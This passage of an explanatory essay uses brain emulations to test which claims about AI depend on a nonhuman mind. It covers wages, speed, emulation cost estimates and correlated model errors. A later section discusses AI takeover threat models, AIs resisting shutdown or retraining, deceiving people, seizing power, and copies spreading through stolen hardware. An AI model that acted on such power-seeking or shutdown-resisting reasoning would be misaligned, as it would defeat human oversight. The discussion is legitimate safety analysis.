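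Expertise may make the problem worse. Fiechter and Kornell (2021), in *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected*, asked people to estimate how many asterisks they had just seen on a screen. Averaging an untrained participant's repeated guesses improved accuracy. After 12 practice rounds with feedback, participants' first guesses were far more accurate, but averaging one person's guesses no longer helped because they were nearly the same each time. Averaging across different people still helped. Twelve practice rounds are far less training than a legal career, but employers would want to copy experts, and experts' repeated answers may add the least.

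AI systems have shared blind spots too. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) points out that a language model can give the same wrong answer every time someone asks. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 on hard multiple-choice questions and found that on 28% of them it was confidently wrong for every person who ran the test. The paper cautions that a few of the questions were ambiguous or had a wrong answer key, and that models can favour certain answer letters.

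Different AI models also make the same mistakes, which copying can't explain. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and counted the majority verdict of 100 people as the right answer. The models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% in a simulation where the models erred independently. The nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent voters. Panels of ten human annotators were equivalent to between four and six, though Kohli had to estimate this from pooled answers.

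A test closer to legal work had a similar result. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

### Which claims about AI need a nonhuman mind

Several common claims about AI workers already hold for copied humans. For example, wages fall if nobody controls the number of copies, as in the contract lawyer's case. Whether the mind is human could still affect how far they fall, because the lawyer's minimum includes whatever she thinks makes life worth living, and an AI may have no such requirement.

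The workforce can also grow much faster than any human population has, limited mainly by how fast people can build what the copies need, such as houses for the Duplicator's copies or hardware for emulations and AI. This growth doesn't depend on the copies being conscious. In his Cold Takes FAQ, Karnofsky argues that digital people who weren't conscious could still be enormously productive.

Copies of one human mind would also share blind spots, as copies of one AI model do. Copying doesn't explain the errors that rival companies' models share, since those models aren't copies of one another. The nearest human equivalent would be lawyers who all went to the same law school and read the same textbooks. An employer who wants variety could copy 20 lawyers from different backgrounds, but Kohli's results suggest that buying models from several companies adds less variety than one might hope.

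Some objections to these claims apply equally to copied humans and AI. One is that demand for contracts is limited. In the example, clients spend $200 million however many lawyers there are, so nearly tripling the number of lawyers doesn't raise their total income. Hanson answered that copies could train for other trades wherever the wage would cover the cost of learning. AI systems could do the same, so in both cases the argument depends on whether there are enough other trades to move into.

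Some physical limits apply only to software, and others apply to all workers. The Duplicator's copies have hands, so a cleaning company could copy its best cleaner. An emulation or an AI would need a robot body to do the same work, and Hanson expected janitors' jobs to be safe for longer than programmers'. A thousand extra farmers can't make wheat ripen sooner, and every kind of worker needs energy and materials.

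The objection that AI lacks creativity could mean that a nonhuman mind can't have original ideas. That claim doesn't apply to copies of a creative person, and the Duplicator can't help settle it. The objection could also mean that a large group of copies will keep having the same ideas. Hanson raised this worry about human copies and thought it would put them at a disadvantage in trades that prize creativity. He thought the sameness might even help in contract law, since a client who was happy with one copy would know what to expect from the next.

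## What changes when a human mind runs faster, or costs more or less to run?

The lawyer's copies worked at ordinary human speed, and their number depended on an invented living cost. For an emulated lawyer, hardware would determine both her speed and her living cost. Speed and cost also affect each other, so it is harder to vary either one alone than it was to vary copying alone.

### Faster thinking and better thinking

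In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes two ways advanced AI could improve at an accelerating rate. In an intelligence explosion, which the statistician I. J. Good described in 1965, a machine better than people at designing machines designs a better one, which designs a better one still. In a speed explosion, the designers only have to think faster as hardware improves.

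Chalmers illustrates the speed explosion with a passage Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. Suppose that two years of work by chip designers always doubles computing speed. If AIs thinking at human speed take over the design work, the first doubling takes two years. The AIs then think twice as fast, so their next two years of work take one calendar year, and the doubling after that takes six months. The intervals (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …) add up to four years, by which time speed would have passed every finite limit. Chalmers notes that the laws of physics rule this out, although he thinks both speed and intelligence might still rise far beyond the human level. Yudkowsky later marked his article as obsolete and stopped endorsing the argument.

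Chalmers observes that a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion are logically independent, and he doesn't count a gain in speed alone as a gain in intelligence. A mathematician who needs fifty years of thought to find a proof would find it in about 18 days at a thousand times human speed. Running her faster wouldn't help if she would never have found it.

Emulations fit the speed explosion well, because an emulated chip designer would think faster on faster chips without anyone needing to understand or improve her mind. An intelligence explosion requires someone to build better minds, and it is doubtful that emulations could do this by redesigning their own. So accelerating hardware progress doesn't depend on a nonhuman mind, though creating a series of ever-cleverer minds might.

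Even the speed explosion needs every part of the design cycle to accelerate along with the designers. Suppose each new generation of chips also takes six months to manufacture, however fast its designers think. Ten doublings then take about nine years instead of four, and each later one takes about six months. Speed still grows quickly, but it no longer becomes infinite in a finite time.

### A four-year lead at a thousand times human speed

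Salamon argued that running emulations faster could allow more time for safety work. She noted that the United States built a nuclear bomb four years before any other country, and imagined a project with a similar lead in developing emulations. If the project had enough hardware to run them at a thousand times human speed, the emulations would have 4,000 subjective years to design careful safety measures during that lead.

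The multiplication is correct for thinking, but research also involves waiting. Suppose a project takes ten years, made up of seven years of thinking and three years of waiting for physical experiments to finish. At a thousand times human speed, the thinking takes about two and a half days. The experiments still take three years, so the project finishes only about 3.3 times sooner. Computer engineers call the general formula Amdahl's law:

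overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (w + (1 − w) ÷ s)

Here w is the share of the original project that people spent waiting, and s is the speed of thought compared with a human's. When w is 0.3, even infinitely fast thinking can't make the project more than 3.33 times as fast.

| Share of the project spent waiting | Thinking 5 times faster | Thinking 100 times faster | Thinking 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
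| None | 5 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 4.8 | 50 | 91 |
| 10% | 3.6 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 30% | 2.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

If 30% of the research is waiting, Salamon's project could use its lead to complete about 13 years' worth of ordinary research, which would still be a valuable advantage but far less than 4,000 years.

Her figure holds up better for work that needs no experiments, such as proving theorems. Some safety research is like this, but some involves training AI models and testing how they behave, which takes computer time. To an emulation running at a thousand times human speed, a month-long training run would seem to last 83 years, though Salamon thought it an advantage that computers would seem slower to emulations, because this would help them keep track of the AI programs they were experimenting with.

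Fast researchers could also reduce the time they spend waiting. With centuries to plan, they could design more informative experiments, run more of them side by side and replace some with calculation. If they cut the waiting in the ten-year project from three years to one, they would finish in about a tenth of the original time. The factor of 3.3 therefore applies to research as people organise it now, and fast thinkers would have good reasons to organise it differently.

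AIs doing research would also have to wait for experiments, so anyone who doubts for this reason that AI could compress a century of science into a few years should have the same doubt about emulations. The two cases would differ if an AI could learn more from each experiment than any human could, but that advantage would come from its mind rather than its speed.

### Copies multiplied by speed

Salamon made her claim on the condition that there is a lot of hardware. The machines that run one emulation at a thousand times human speed could instead run a thousand emulations at human speed, or a hundred at ten times human speed. Each arrangement produces 1,000 hours of thinking every hour:

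total thinking = number of copies × speed

On a fixed amount of hardware, the owner can run emulations faster only by running fewer copies. A writer who imagines a million copies of a scientist, each thinking a thousand times faster than normal, is assuming enough hardware for a billion emulations at normal speed. The hourly bill is the number of copies multiplied by their speed and by the hourly cost of running one copy at normal speed, so the writer is also assuming that somebody can pay it.

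If better chips double the thinking that a given budget can buy, the budget can pay for researchers who are twice as fast or for twice as many researchers, but not both. Chalmers notes that the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, who set out the speed explosion in 1985, also discussed a rapidly growing population of AI researchers.

Whether it is better to run more copies or a faster one depends on the work. Copies can divide up separate jobs such as contracts, while a long proof needs speed. Research that involves a lot of waiting falls in between. If waiting takes up 30% of a project, thinking ten times faster gets it done 2.7 times as fast, and thinking a thousand times faster gets it done only 3.3 times as fast. An owner with enough hardware for a thousand human-speed emulations could therefore run a hundred projects, each with one researcher at ten times human speed. That would get about 80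 times as much research done as running one researcher on a single project at a thousand times human speed.

The simple rule may be wrong for brains because it treats processing power as the scarce resource. Zanichelli and colleagues report that memory and the connections between chips now limit simulations of mammalian brains more than processing power does. While an emulation runs, the chips have to hold the state of every synapse, however slowly she thinks, so running her at half speed doesn't free half the chips for a second copy. Two copies could share the chips only by taking turns, with the owner saving one and loading the other. If the chips have spare processing power, the owner can speed her up without buying more hardware, which increases the total amount of thinking.

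Turning many chips into one very fast mind is harder, because the chips have to exchange signals after every small step of simulated time, and the signals take time to travel. Beyond some speed, adding chips doesn't help.

### What an emulation might cost

How much these limits matter depends on the numbers. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 post by djbinder on the forum LessWrong, estimates them in detail. Djbinder is a researcher who trained as a physicist and has worked for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy.

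The calculation starts with a model based on Zanichelli and colleagues' data. The model splits each neuron into five electrical compartments and updates 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses 10,000 times for every second of brain activity. At human speed, this takes 1.4 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations a second, 98% of them for synapses. djbinder measures hardware in H100s, Nvidia chips that AI companies use. The arithmetic alone would take about 209,000 H100s, and fetching every synapse from memory at every step would raise that to between 400,000 and a million.

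A better program could avoid most of this work by updating a synapse only when a signal reaches it. Neurons in the cortex (the brain's outer layer) fire only about one to five times a second, so more than 99.9% of the synapse updates have no signal to process. djbinder expects skipping them to make the whole simulation 10 to 50 times faster, and using less precise numbers would double the speed again.

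Memory is then the limit. The estimate allows for synapses that change as the emulation learns, which Zanichelli and colleagues' model leaves out, and this roughly doubles the storage each synapse needs. The full state is three to five petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), while an H100 holds 80 gigabytes. djbinder's high estimate is 40,000 chips. The central estimate of 20,000 and the low estimate of 10,000 assume that engineers can also delete many of the weakest synapses without changing the person, which nobody has tested in a detailed brain model. At $2 an hour per chip, an emulation would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, with a central estimate of $40,000.

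These chips could run her at up to about five times human speed. Each step of the simulation covers 100 microseconds, so at human speed the chips have that long to calculate it and exchange the results. In the central case, each chip handles about 4.3 million neurons and needs about 11 microseconds for the calculation. At five times human speed the chips have 20 microseconds per step, which leaves some time for communication. At ten times they have 10 microseconds, which isn't enough even for the calculation. At 100 times they would have one microsecond, about as long as a message takes to travel between two chips and back, so no number of chips would be enough.

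On these figures, Salamon's project could give each researcher 20 years of thinking during its four-year lead, not 4,000. If 30% of research time is spent waiting, the project could complete about nine years' worth of ordinary research in that period.

djbinder also compares the cost with that of a senior professional who charges $200 an hour. At between one and five times human speed, an emulation that costs $40,000 an hour does between one and five hours of thinking in that time. Each hour of thought then costs between $8,000 and $40,000, which is 40 to 200 times the professional's rate. This range uses only the central cost. At $80,000 an hour and human speed, the emulation would be 400 times as expensive.

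### How far to trust the estimate

djbinder wrote the post with help from the AI model Claude and says that Claude wrote most of the appendices, which contain the detailed hardware calculation. The post calls these figures rough, and it notes that no published test covers the cost of sending signals among tens of thousands of chips.

Fudan University's simulation ran at 1/120 of real speed, which suggests that djbinder's estimate may be optimistic. djbinder's emulation would use about 40% more chips than Fudan's simulation and more complicated neurons, yet run up to 600 times faster. Differences between the chips may account for some of the speedup, but most of it would have to come from software that nobody has yet shown working at that size.

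Emulations could also turn out much cheaper. In a report for Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain does. Even with all its savings, djbinder's emulation needs between 300 and 1,000 times that much. Carlsmith's range is enormous, though, with a less than 10% chance that the brain's tasks require more than 10²¹ operations a second. He also warned that his report doesn't settle how much memory such a computer would need, and memory sets the price here.

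His figure is for a machine that does what the brain can do by any method, whereas an emulation has to do it the way the brain does. Training a smaller network to imitate the expensive emulation, which is called distillation, is one way to narrow the gap. djbinder thinks this might capture a person's next few seconds of behaviour at a reasonable cost, but is much less confident that it could capture how her beliefs and memories develop over years. The more an emulation relies on imitation, the closer it comes to the language model trained on a diary, which can sound like the diarist without having her memories.

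Falling hardware prices would make an emulation cheaper to run without changing it, though they would make AI cheaper too. The price of a chip-hour would have to halve between five and eight times to bring an emulated hour down to $200. Zanichelli and colleagues want engineers to design computers that overcome the limits on memory and communication, which might reduce the cost further or raise the maximum speed.

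### The price of AI

A 2,000-word memo is about 3,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that language models produce. djbinder puts the price of a leading model at $10 to $30 per million tokens, so the memo costs between 3 and 9 cents. An emulated person might take three hours to write it, at a cost of $120,000 if she runs at human speed. By this measure the emulation is more than a million times as expensive.

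The comparison understates the cost of using AI, because many models work through a problem at length before they answer, and the user pays for those tokens too. Even if a model used a hundred times as many tokens, the memo would cost between $3 and $9. It may also be worse than the person's memo, but it would have to be much worse to justify paying the person instead.

djbinder offers a second comparison that doesn't depend on what companies charge. If each instance of a leading model runs on 8 to 16 H100s, the 20,000 chips that one emulation needs could run between 1,250 and 2,500 instances at once. If future models need 100 chips each, they could still run 200.

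The number of chips also limits how many emulations could run at once. The post uses a forecast that the world will have AI chips equivalent to 40 million H100s at the end of 2026. If each emulation needs the equivalent of 20,000 H100s, all of those chips could run about 2,000 emulations, and 1% of them could run 20. Salamon imagined that software for digital minds might arrive after hardware had been accumulating for a long time, so that there could quickly be billions of copies. At the same rate, a billion emulations would need 500,000 times the forecast stock.

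### Which conclusions depend on the price

An emulation as expensive as djbinder's could still be copied, but her owner would rarely have a reason to run a second instance. Hanson's prediction about wages depends on copies earning more than they cost, and an accountant who charges $200 an hour wouldn't cover a running cost of at least $8,000 an hour. Running a copy for a 2,000-hour working year would cost between $16 million and $80 million. A company might pay that for a few exceptional people, such as a chip designer at a critical moment in a project.

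| Assumed cost of an hour's thinking | Effect of copying on a $200 fee | People worth copying |
|---|---|---|
| $8,000 to $40,000 (djbinder's central case) | None | A few whose work is worth tens of millions of dollars a year |
| $200 (a senior professional's rate) | The fee can't rise far above $200 | Skilled people in short supply |
| A few dollars or less (AI) | The fee falls close to the cost of hardware | Almost anyone with a useful skill |

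The middle row shows that copying matters even when it doesn't make anyone cheaper to hire. If demand for accountants rose, clients could pay for copies at $200 an hour, so accountants couldn't charge much more than that. With only human accountants, a shortage could keep fees high for decades.

An emulation's price can also mislead someone who is sorting conclusions with the three cases. Suppose she tests the claim that accountants' fees will fall to the cost of hardware, using djbinder's price for the emulation. The claim fails for humans and emulations but holds for AI, so she would conclude that the AI's nonhuman mind or its training is responsible. She would be right in one sense, since AI is cheap partly because its developers can use any method that works and don't have to reproduce 170 trillion synapses. But she would be wrong to think that AI must have some aptitude for accounting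 that people lack, because a human mind that cost as little to run would push fees down just as far.

Emulations and AI both need hardware time to think, but on djbinder's figures the cost differs by a factor of at least hundreds. Moving from an emulation to an AI therefore changes the price of thinking as well as the mind, unless the thought experiment sets the two prices equal.

Setting them equal is legitimate, since a thought experiment doesn't have to describe the first emulation that anyone could build. But the writer needs to state the price, as Karnofsky did for the Duplicator, so that readers can vary it and see how the result changes. If each copy cost 1,000 units of goods instead of 10, his hundred people could afford about one copy in the first decade, and the loop between people and ideas would hardly start.

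Many arguments about emulations are explicit only about copying and speed, and leave the reader to assume that emulations are cheap. Some conclusions hold without that assumption. Copies of a lawyer would misread the same clause, and a fast thinker would still have to wait for experiments, whether she cost $2 an hour or $40,000. Other conclusions, such as falling wages, a rapidly growing workforce and a long lead in research, depend on price because someone has to pay for a great deal of thinking.

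The right price to assume depends on the question. An investor who wants to know whether an emulation company could make money should use djbinder's estimate or a better one. Someone using emulations to test whether a conclusion about AI depends on AI having a nonhuman mind should assume the emulations cost as much and run as fast as AI, then check that the assumed number of copies, their speed and the hardware are consistent.

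## Would emulated humans be as dangerous as AI?

An emulation's speed, price and number of copies can all change while its mind stays human. To see how much of the danger from AI comes from its nonhuman mind, we can instead hold speed, price and number of copies fixed and vary the kind of mind.

AI safety researchers worry most about takeover. In the usual story, developers train a very capable AI whose goals differ from the ones they intended. More money, computers and influence would help the AI achieve its goals, whatever they are, so it takes control from the people who might otherwise switch it off. This argument has no premise about what kind of mind the AI has, so it might apply to a human mind too.

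### Four minds in the same position

In an online debate about AI risk that began in January 2023, one participant told the same story about four different minds. In the first version, somebody scans a randomly chosen modern American, runs the emulation at 1,000 times human speed and sets a billion copies to work throughout the economy. Automatic training makes the copies more competent every week. (The story adds forced work and constant retraining to the software features, which complicates the comparison.) Within a few years the copies run almost everything. They could easily take the remaining power and remake the world to suit themselves rather than the companies and governments that created them. They already know this, because they can read the public warnings about it, and they can see that the warnings have no effect because the profits are too large.

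The second version replaces the American with a random human from the past 10,000 years, whose values would probably clash with modern ones. In the third, the worker is an intelligent octopus from another Earth where evolution went differently. The fourth is an artificial neural network, which never had a body, predators or a family.

For each mind, the participant guessed the chance that it would seize power and the chance of an existential catastrophe, which usually means human extinction or some other permanent ruin of humanity's future. The last column below divides the second guess by the first. If a catastrophe can only happen through a seizure of power, the result is the chance of catastrophe once a seizure has happened.

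| Mind | Seizes power | Existential catastrophe | Catastrophe if it seizes power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern American | 90% | 15% | 17% |
| Human from the past 10,000 years | 96% | 25% | 26% |
| Intelligent octopus | 98% | 75% | 77% |
| Artificial neural network | 98% | 95% | 97% |

The chance of a takeover hardly depends on which mind is copied, while the chance of catastrophe rises more than sixfold from the first row to the last. An ordinary American couldn't take over the world even if she wanted to. By the rule for sorting conclusions, a billion fast copies in control of the economy are enough for a takeover even if the mind is human, but what they do afterwards depends heavily on which mind was copied.

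The kind of mind affects the first column more than it seems to. On these guesses, the American has a 10% chance of leaving power alone and the neural network has a 2% chance, so the human is five times as likely to hold back, though still unlikely to.

Most of the rise in the chance of catastrophe comes between the second row and the third, where the mind stops being human. That step adds 50 percentage points, and replacing the octopus with a neural network adds 20 more. Going from emulation to AI changes both the kind of mind and its origin, and the octopus helps separate the two. It evolved, as humans did, but it shares none of our culture and very little of our biology. If the guesses are right, being nonhuman matters more than being artificial, although dividing the risk this way assumes that the effects of the features add together.

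In a similar thought experiment, a company breeds octopuses until they can do the work of the best AI researchers. Some people doubt that this helps much. One reader objected that an octopus with so many unnatural abilities might as well be called an AI. Another found it helpful because the word "AI" made her think of a tool or a calculating machine, whereas a clever octopus was like a person, only stranger, and she wouldn't trust a person in that position either.

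The story also assumes a vast amount of hardware. On djbinder's central estimate, a billion copies at 1,000 times human speed would need about 500 million times the forecast world stock of AI chips for the end of 2026, and the chips couldn't run anyone that fast. So the emulations in the story must be as cheap to run and as fast as AI might become. A takeover might need far less thinking than this, though. A billion emulations working day and night at human speed would already be a large share of the world's workforce.

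The participant called the percentages gut feelings and based them on history. Conquests, genocides and coups suggested that the weaker side usually does badly when the other side has all the power, and does worse the more their values differ. Milder cases, such as tobacco companies making their products more addictive, suggested the same. Humans differ from each other enough to commit genocide. For the octopus, the best evidence is how humans treat other animals, the only case on record of one intelligent species having nearly complete power over others. There is no historical evidence for the neural network.

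### Would the copies rebel?

A sceptic in the debate accepted that the copied American would probably seize power but didn't think this was much evidence about AI. An enslaved person who gets a chance to take over the world will take it to end her slavery. In the usual story about AI, the machine has some goal other than escape and takes over because people are in the way. If the two takeovers have different causes, finding one likely is no reason to expect the other.

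The sceptic also thought the constant retraining might prevent a rebellion. Workers who enjoy their jobs are probably more efficient, so a process that rewards efficiency could make the copies enjoy theirs. The participant who proposed the four cases agreed that this was a reason for hope, provided the copies became content before they became powerful enough to rebel.

Carlsmith's framework helps to separate these motives. In a 2025 essay on whether AIs with alien motives can be safe, he names four things that determine whether an AI will try to seize power, and they apply just as well to a person.

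| Part of the motivation | When it makes a seizure more likely | For the copied American |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | The best peaceful option is a bad one | Endless unpaid work is a very bad option, and wages and holidays would improve it |
| Inhibition | The mind doesn't object to the methods, such as lying or violence | Her conscience survives the scan, whatever it was like |
| Failure aversion | The mind doesn't much fear a failed attempt | She may fear deletion less if other copies of her would survive |
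| Ambition | The mind badly wants what power would bring | She may want freedom, money or a better world |

The sceptic's objection is about whether the copies are satisfied. Suppose the company paid them, gave them time off and let them quit. If the participant's 90% estimate then dropped to 20%, most of the danger in the first case came from how the copies were treated, and that case would be a poor guide to an AI that has no complaints. If it dropped only to 80%, the danger came mostly from power being available to someone who could use it, and the comparison with AI would be much stronger. The participant gave no estimate for well-treated copies, so we don't know which explanation is right.

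One participant argued that people refrain from destroying each other because their abilities are similar. On this view, courts, elections and reputation restrain people only while nobody is much more capable than everyone else, and would fail if one person were even three times as capable as the rest. The sceptic agreed that similar abilities were a major reason, but said people often pass up money or power they could take without being caught, so we shouldn't be confident that humans are very power-seeking.

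No one has measured how large a gap in ability would make these restraints fail, but the exchange helps identify which kinds would survive the move to software. A scan would copy a person's conscience, but her fear of the police depends on their ability to stop her, and they couldn't stop a billion copies that think 1,000 times faster than they do. Whether the first case should get 90% or much less therefore depends on how much of ordinary good behaviour comes from conscience. Studying people who are roughly equal can't settle this, because both kinds of restraint act on them at once.

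### What would they do with the world?

The 15% and the 75% depend on how the winners would treat everyone else. Another participant reversed the octopus case, so that you are the emulation and your billion copies work for a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. The original case didn't rely on any particular fact about octopuses, so the danger should be the same. But you would have little reason to exterminate them. You would be too powerful to fear them, and letting them keep their planet would mean giving up almost nothing compared with the resources in the rest of the universe, so killing them for it would be like wiping out all the wildlife on Earth to gain a penny.

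The participant who had proposed the cases replied that the symmetry fails because we do know something about humans. Some human cultures value leaving strangers to live as they like, but many people, perhaps most, wouldn't extend this to octopuses, and we have no particular reason to think octopuses would have this value at all. Powerful groups could often have made concessions that were minor for them and meant a lot to the weak, but they usually didn't, as with factory farming.

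The first speaker answered that sparing a civilisation takes only a minimum of compassion, if doing so takes few enough resources. Some species survive because people spend money on protecting wildlife, and if one person could save a species by paying a penny, no species would die out. The speaker said that anything resembling a person would make the same choice, including a language model that had learned from human culture. The second speaker admitted to having been too pessimistic, but wanted evidence for the claim about language models, which depends on how human-like those models are.

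The two examples differ in who has to agree. To end factory farming, millions of shoppers would have to pay more for their meals, while a single rich donor can buy a forest. A world run by emulations would be more like the forest case only if some of them were willing to pay to protect the weaker side and the others let them. A billion copies of one American might quarrel over details, but if she didn't care about the weaker side, probably none of her copies would. Emulations of a thousand different people would almost certainly include someone who cared.

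People also disagree partly because they mean different things by "catastrophe". In the reversed story, the octopuses keep one planet and the humans get everything else. This isn't a catastrophe if the word means extinction, but it is if the word means a civilisation losing the ability to shape nearly all of its future. A kindly American emulation with absolute power could leave everybody alive and comfortable and still be a catastrophe in the second sense, so the 15% may be too low if that is what we mean.

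### Human motives and unlimited power

Carlsmith wrote his essay partly in response to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an AI built with present methods will end up with a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn high scores in training. They think the world such an AI would like best would be worthless to humans, and that a superintelligent AI could create it. This is close to the reasoning behind the 95% in the fourth row.

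Carlsmith thinks this is a version of an older and more general argument that an AI's motives have to be "exactly right" because extreme optimisation turns a small mistake into a total loss. For example, a ruler who wanted people to be happy but gave no weight to variety might fill the universe with copies of a single pleasant afternoon. Such a ruler need not have alien motives. He says that if we were building systems to pursue long-term goals with unlimited power, both alien motives and human-like motives with other flaws, possibly even minor ones, would be a problem.

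If small errors in values are fatal, a billion copies of a decent American are almost as dangerous as the neural network, because her values aren't exactly right either. The first row should then be close to 95%, not 15%. Anyone who believes both the 15% and the 95% has to think that human values are close enough to one another for one person's ideal world to be worth something to the rest of us, but that an AI's values would be too far away. Carlsmith thinks the question of whether the argument about small errors also applies between humans is interesting and important, but he leaves it aside in this essay.

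Carlsmith instead denies that anyone needs to build an AI fit to rule. Yudkowsky calls an AI a "sovereign" if its values are so good that people could safely let it run the future with no way of correcting it. Even that AI would take over the world, although it would do good things with it. Carlsmith wants an AI that follows instructions and turns down opportunities to go rogue, meaning to deceive people, resist being shut down or seize power. It doesn't need to share our idea of a good future. It only needs to refuse these actions whenever they become possible, as an honest accountant refuses to steal from a client even if she thinks the client's plans for the money are foolish.

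He argues that strange motives can be good enough for this. People have long been able to alter pictures in ways that fool image-recognition models but not humans. Yet the models can be reliable enough for practical use, including on pictures unlike those in their training. Similarly, an AI could refuse to go rogue for reasons no human would have, as long as it refused in the dangerous situations it actually met.

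An emulation might be less willing than an AI to be shut down or have its values changed. Carlsmith notes that humans generally resist being shut down, because it kills them, and resist having their values rewritten, because it is brainwashing, yet they aren't trying to kill everyone. An emulated human would presumably feel the same way about deletion and retraining. Developers can at least try to train an AI to accept both, and if they succeed, the AI is safer to employ. Being human helps if a mind is going to rule the world, because its idea of a good world will be more like ours, but it may be a handicap if the mind has to let other people switch it off.

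Carlsmith still expects alien motives to make an AI's behaviour harder to predict in new situations. He also worries that an AI might keep to the letter of its prohibitions while finding some other route to power. Although he is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares, he calls it extremely dangerous to rely on strange minds smarter than us to turn down power, and he wants people to stop doing so as soon as they can. He wrote this shortly before taking a job at Anthropic, which builds such systems.

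### Many people's emulations instead of one

All four cases copy a single mind. In 2025, a supporter of emulation argued on an AI safety forum for a world in which emulations of many different people compete with one another. He said he would want to live in that world, and that it seemed more interesting than one run by a benevolent machine.

He begins with the relationship between a person and her own emulation. AI safety researchers want to know whether a more capable mind can reliably share the values of a less capable one. He thinks a fast emulation shows that this is possible in principle, because it starts with all of the original's values, loves the same people and wants the same problems solved. He expects that a typical emulation would care at least a little about its original and would protect her if it became all-powerful. But an emulation whose original made it work constantly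 for nothing might plot to take its old life back, and one that ran 10,000 times faster than everything around it might go mad.

Even if he is right, this protects only people who have emulations. The copied American would look after the American she was copied from, and everybody else would depend on her general decency, so his proposal needs many emulations. He suggests starting with more than ten people once the technology has been well tested, and perhaps eventually emulating everyone.

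One critic doubted that an emulation would stay loyal even to its original. He thought his own values had changed over the past ten years, and a copy running faster would change sooner. At 1,000 times human speed, ten years of experience take less than four days. At five times, the fastest that djbinder's chips could run, they take two years. The supporter replied that people usually approve of how their values have changed, and that he still felt protective of the person he was 10 or 15 years ago. The critic pointed out that the person approving already has the new values, so after a century of change an emulation may be happy with what it has become even if its original is not.

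A more serious objection is that some people wish others harm, and a perfect copy of such a person would too. The critic who raised this mentioned preachers who seemed pleased that Hell exists, and suspected that somebody alive today would build a real Hell if they had the power. Even a technically perfect emulation of that person could be worse for everyone else than extinction.

The supporter answered that the others would band together and enforce rules, as people do now. Suppose one person in a hundred would do something monstrous with absolute power. If the company in the first case picks one person at random, there's a 1% chance of disaster from this cause. If it picks a hundred people, there's a 63% chance that at least one is dangerous but almost no chance that most are, so a dangerous person is much less likely to be in charge.

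This works only if the monster stays in the minority, and copying makes that harder. Suppose the hundred people start with one emulation each, and 99 of them never copy themselves while the other doubles her copies every month. After seven months she has 128 and outnumbers the rest. A small group in a human society can't grow that fast. The emulations would need some limit on copying, or an equal right to copy, and they would have to agree on it within the first few months.

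The critic who mentioned the preachers also thought that emulations might lose to something less human. A company that uses only faithful emulations is stuck with human limits, such as holding only about seven items in mind at once. A rival willing to redesign minds could give them a working memory of a million items and a natural talent for mathematics. If the rival wins, the world of human emulations is only a stage on the way to a world of alien minds, and the risk moves from the first row of the table towards the fourth. The supporter thought that governments could ban reckless changes, or that companies with careful standards could win if they started with a big enough lead. Developers who want to build AI safely face the same competition from developers who don't, so emulations don't avoid this problem, though they might have more time to think about it.

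Emulations could also be victims. Someone with a private server could do anything to the people on it without anyone knowing. One critic expected governments to neglect emulations' rights, because modern democracies are stable partly because their citizens could rise up, and people on somebody else's computer can't. An emulation in that position would have a better reason to seize power than the average AI.

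### Stolen computers and rising rents

Some dangers remain even if all the emulations are kind and well treated. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, concluded that much of the risk depends on computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can enforce their property rights over computing time, but it is more likely to upset the balance of power between countries if computing time is easy to steal.

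Theft matters more with emulations than with ordinary programs because stolen computing time can be used to run more people. Suppose a government emulates a skilled hacker on 20,000 chips, djbinder's central estimate, and each copy of her can break into another 20,000 chips every month and run a new copy there. After 11 months there would be 2,048 of her, slightly more than the forecast world stock of AI chips could support. An AI hacker could spread in the same way but reach a higher limit. If each instance needed 8 to 16 chips, the same stock could run between 2.5 and 5 million of them. A thief who stole the emulation along with the chips wouldn't need a hacker of his own, because he could run her.

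This is also a reason to prefer that emulation arrives early. Eckersley and Sandberg thought it would be safer if it came sooner, since slower processors would make its effects more gradual. On 2026 hardware, the hacker could run only about 2,000 copies. If computers were a million times more plentiful when the first emulation worked, the same theft could produce billions. They also suggested, with less confidence, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because there would then be more emulations at the start. Presumably many scans would be waiting when the software was ready, so the first emulations would come from many people instead of one. That would reduce the worry about a single personality running the world.

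Whether researchers should publish their methods depends on security too. Eckersley and Sandberg think that open research makes emulation safer if the computers running emulations can be kept secure, but might make it more dangerous if computers are hopelessly insecure. They tentatively favour openness and free software, because some arguments suggest that good security is possible. A critic of emulation research worries instead that researchers must build partial brain emulations before whole ones, and that AI developers could use what they learn from the partial ones to make more capable machines that aren't human at all.

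Good security doesn't stop people who own no property from being priced out of the land they need for food and housing. Suppose a hectare rents for $1,000 a year as farmland, and a company that runs emulations would pay $100,000 a year to put a data centre on it. The owner will rent it to the company unless the people living on it can match that price, and they can't if emulations have already pushed down their wages. This can happen without anyone stealing from them or wishing them harm. An online debate about Hanson's predictions compared such people to draft horses. When motor vehicles could pull loads more cheaply, horses no longer earned the cost of their feed, and many were slaughtered.

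The other side in that debate replied that horses depended on humans for most of their food, whereas people grow their own, and that emulations would need so little that plenty of farmland would be left. The first side answered that owners would keep making copies as long as it was profitable, until the copies had taken up all the land. As with wages, price matters. If an hour of an emulation's thinking cost $8,000 or more, hardly anyone would replace a wheat field with emulations. A landowner would have the same reason to evict his tenants for emulations as for AI if the two were equally cheap.

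## Do moral conclusions about emulations carry over to AI?

In the takeover story, a company forced a billion copies of an American to work without pay and kept retraining them. This treatment mattered there because it gave the copies a reason to rebel. It also seems wrong even if they never rebel, which raises the question of whether it would be wrong to treat an AI the same way.

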